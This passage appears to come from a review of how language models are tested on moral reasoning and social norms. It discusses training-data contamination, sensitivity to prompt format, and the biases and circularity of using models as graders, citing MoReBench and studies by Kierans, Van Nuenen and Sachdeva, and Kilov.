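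If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering them rather than by reasoning. Knowing that people keep quiet in quiet carriages doesn't count as this kind of contamination, because anyone reasoning about that norm needs to know it.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recover an argument's conclusion from its premises, or the premises from the conclusion, using three articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When the researchers removed the source passage from the questions that asked for a conclusion, most scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The researchers infer that the models already knew these well-known arguments and that the passage sometimes distracted them.

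Test makers can reduce the risk that a model has seen the test material in training by keeping questions private, as MoReBench does with half of its dilemmas, or by using recent material. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 for this reason. Both protections weaken with time, as newer models train on later text and private questions leak. Inventing new norms for each round of testing would protect a test for longer.

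A model's score can depend on how a test asks its questions as well as on their content. The first twelve models that Kierans and colleagues tested scored between 0.39 and 0.51. In a follow-up with five models, telling the models how they would be graded and how many premises to find raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.58. Some of the original errors came from models listing several possible conclusions when the scoring allowed only one.

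Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for verdicts in three ways, including one that presented the story without any instructions. All three verdicts matched in only 35.7 per cent of cases. That figure overstates how unstable verdicts are on ordinary posts, because the researchers picked equal numbers of cases from four types of verdict, giving unclear cases more weight. They also used another model to convert free-form replies into verdicts, and even two people doing the same conversion agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Still, a single prompt is not enough, so a test should ask in several formats and report the range of scores.

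### Models as graders

People are slow and expensive graders, so researchers often use a language model instead. Such graders can give higher scores to answers that are longer, appear in a particular position, or match the grader's own style. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues raise the deeper problem of circularity. A model can check whether another model has identified the relevant facts only if it can identify them itself, which is the ability being tested.

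MoReBench avoids some of this by giving the grader a specific criterion to check. Its grader, GPT-oss-120b, matched the experts' labels about as well as a second expert did, with a macro F1 of 77.2 against the expert's 74.9. But GPT-oss-120b was also one of the models being graded, so it would have been useful to repeat the grading with a model from another company.

Kierans and colleagues' grader agreed only moderately with a human grader (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They chose it because it best matched human grades on answers from two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, so it may have misjudged answers in other styles. It could also give no credit to a model that stated both parts of a two-part claim correctly but separately.

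When norms differ between communities, the grading model may lack the knowledge being tested. If it treats a clean plate as polite everywhere, it will mark down a model that correctly advises leaving some food in Egypt. The correct verdicts should therefore come from surveys of the community, and a program can compare the model's answers with them. The grading model can then answer narrower questions, such as whether an explanation mentions the hospital, and members of the community can check a sample of its decisions for each model tested.
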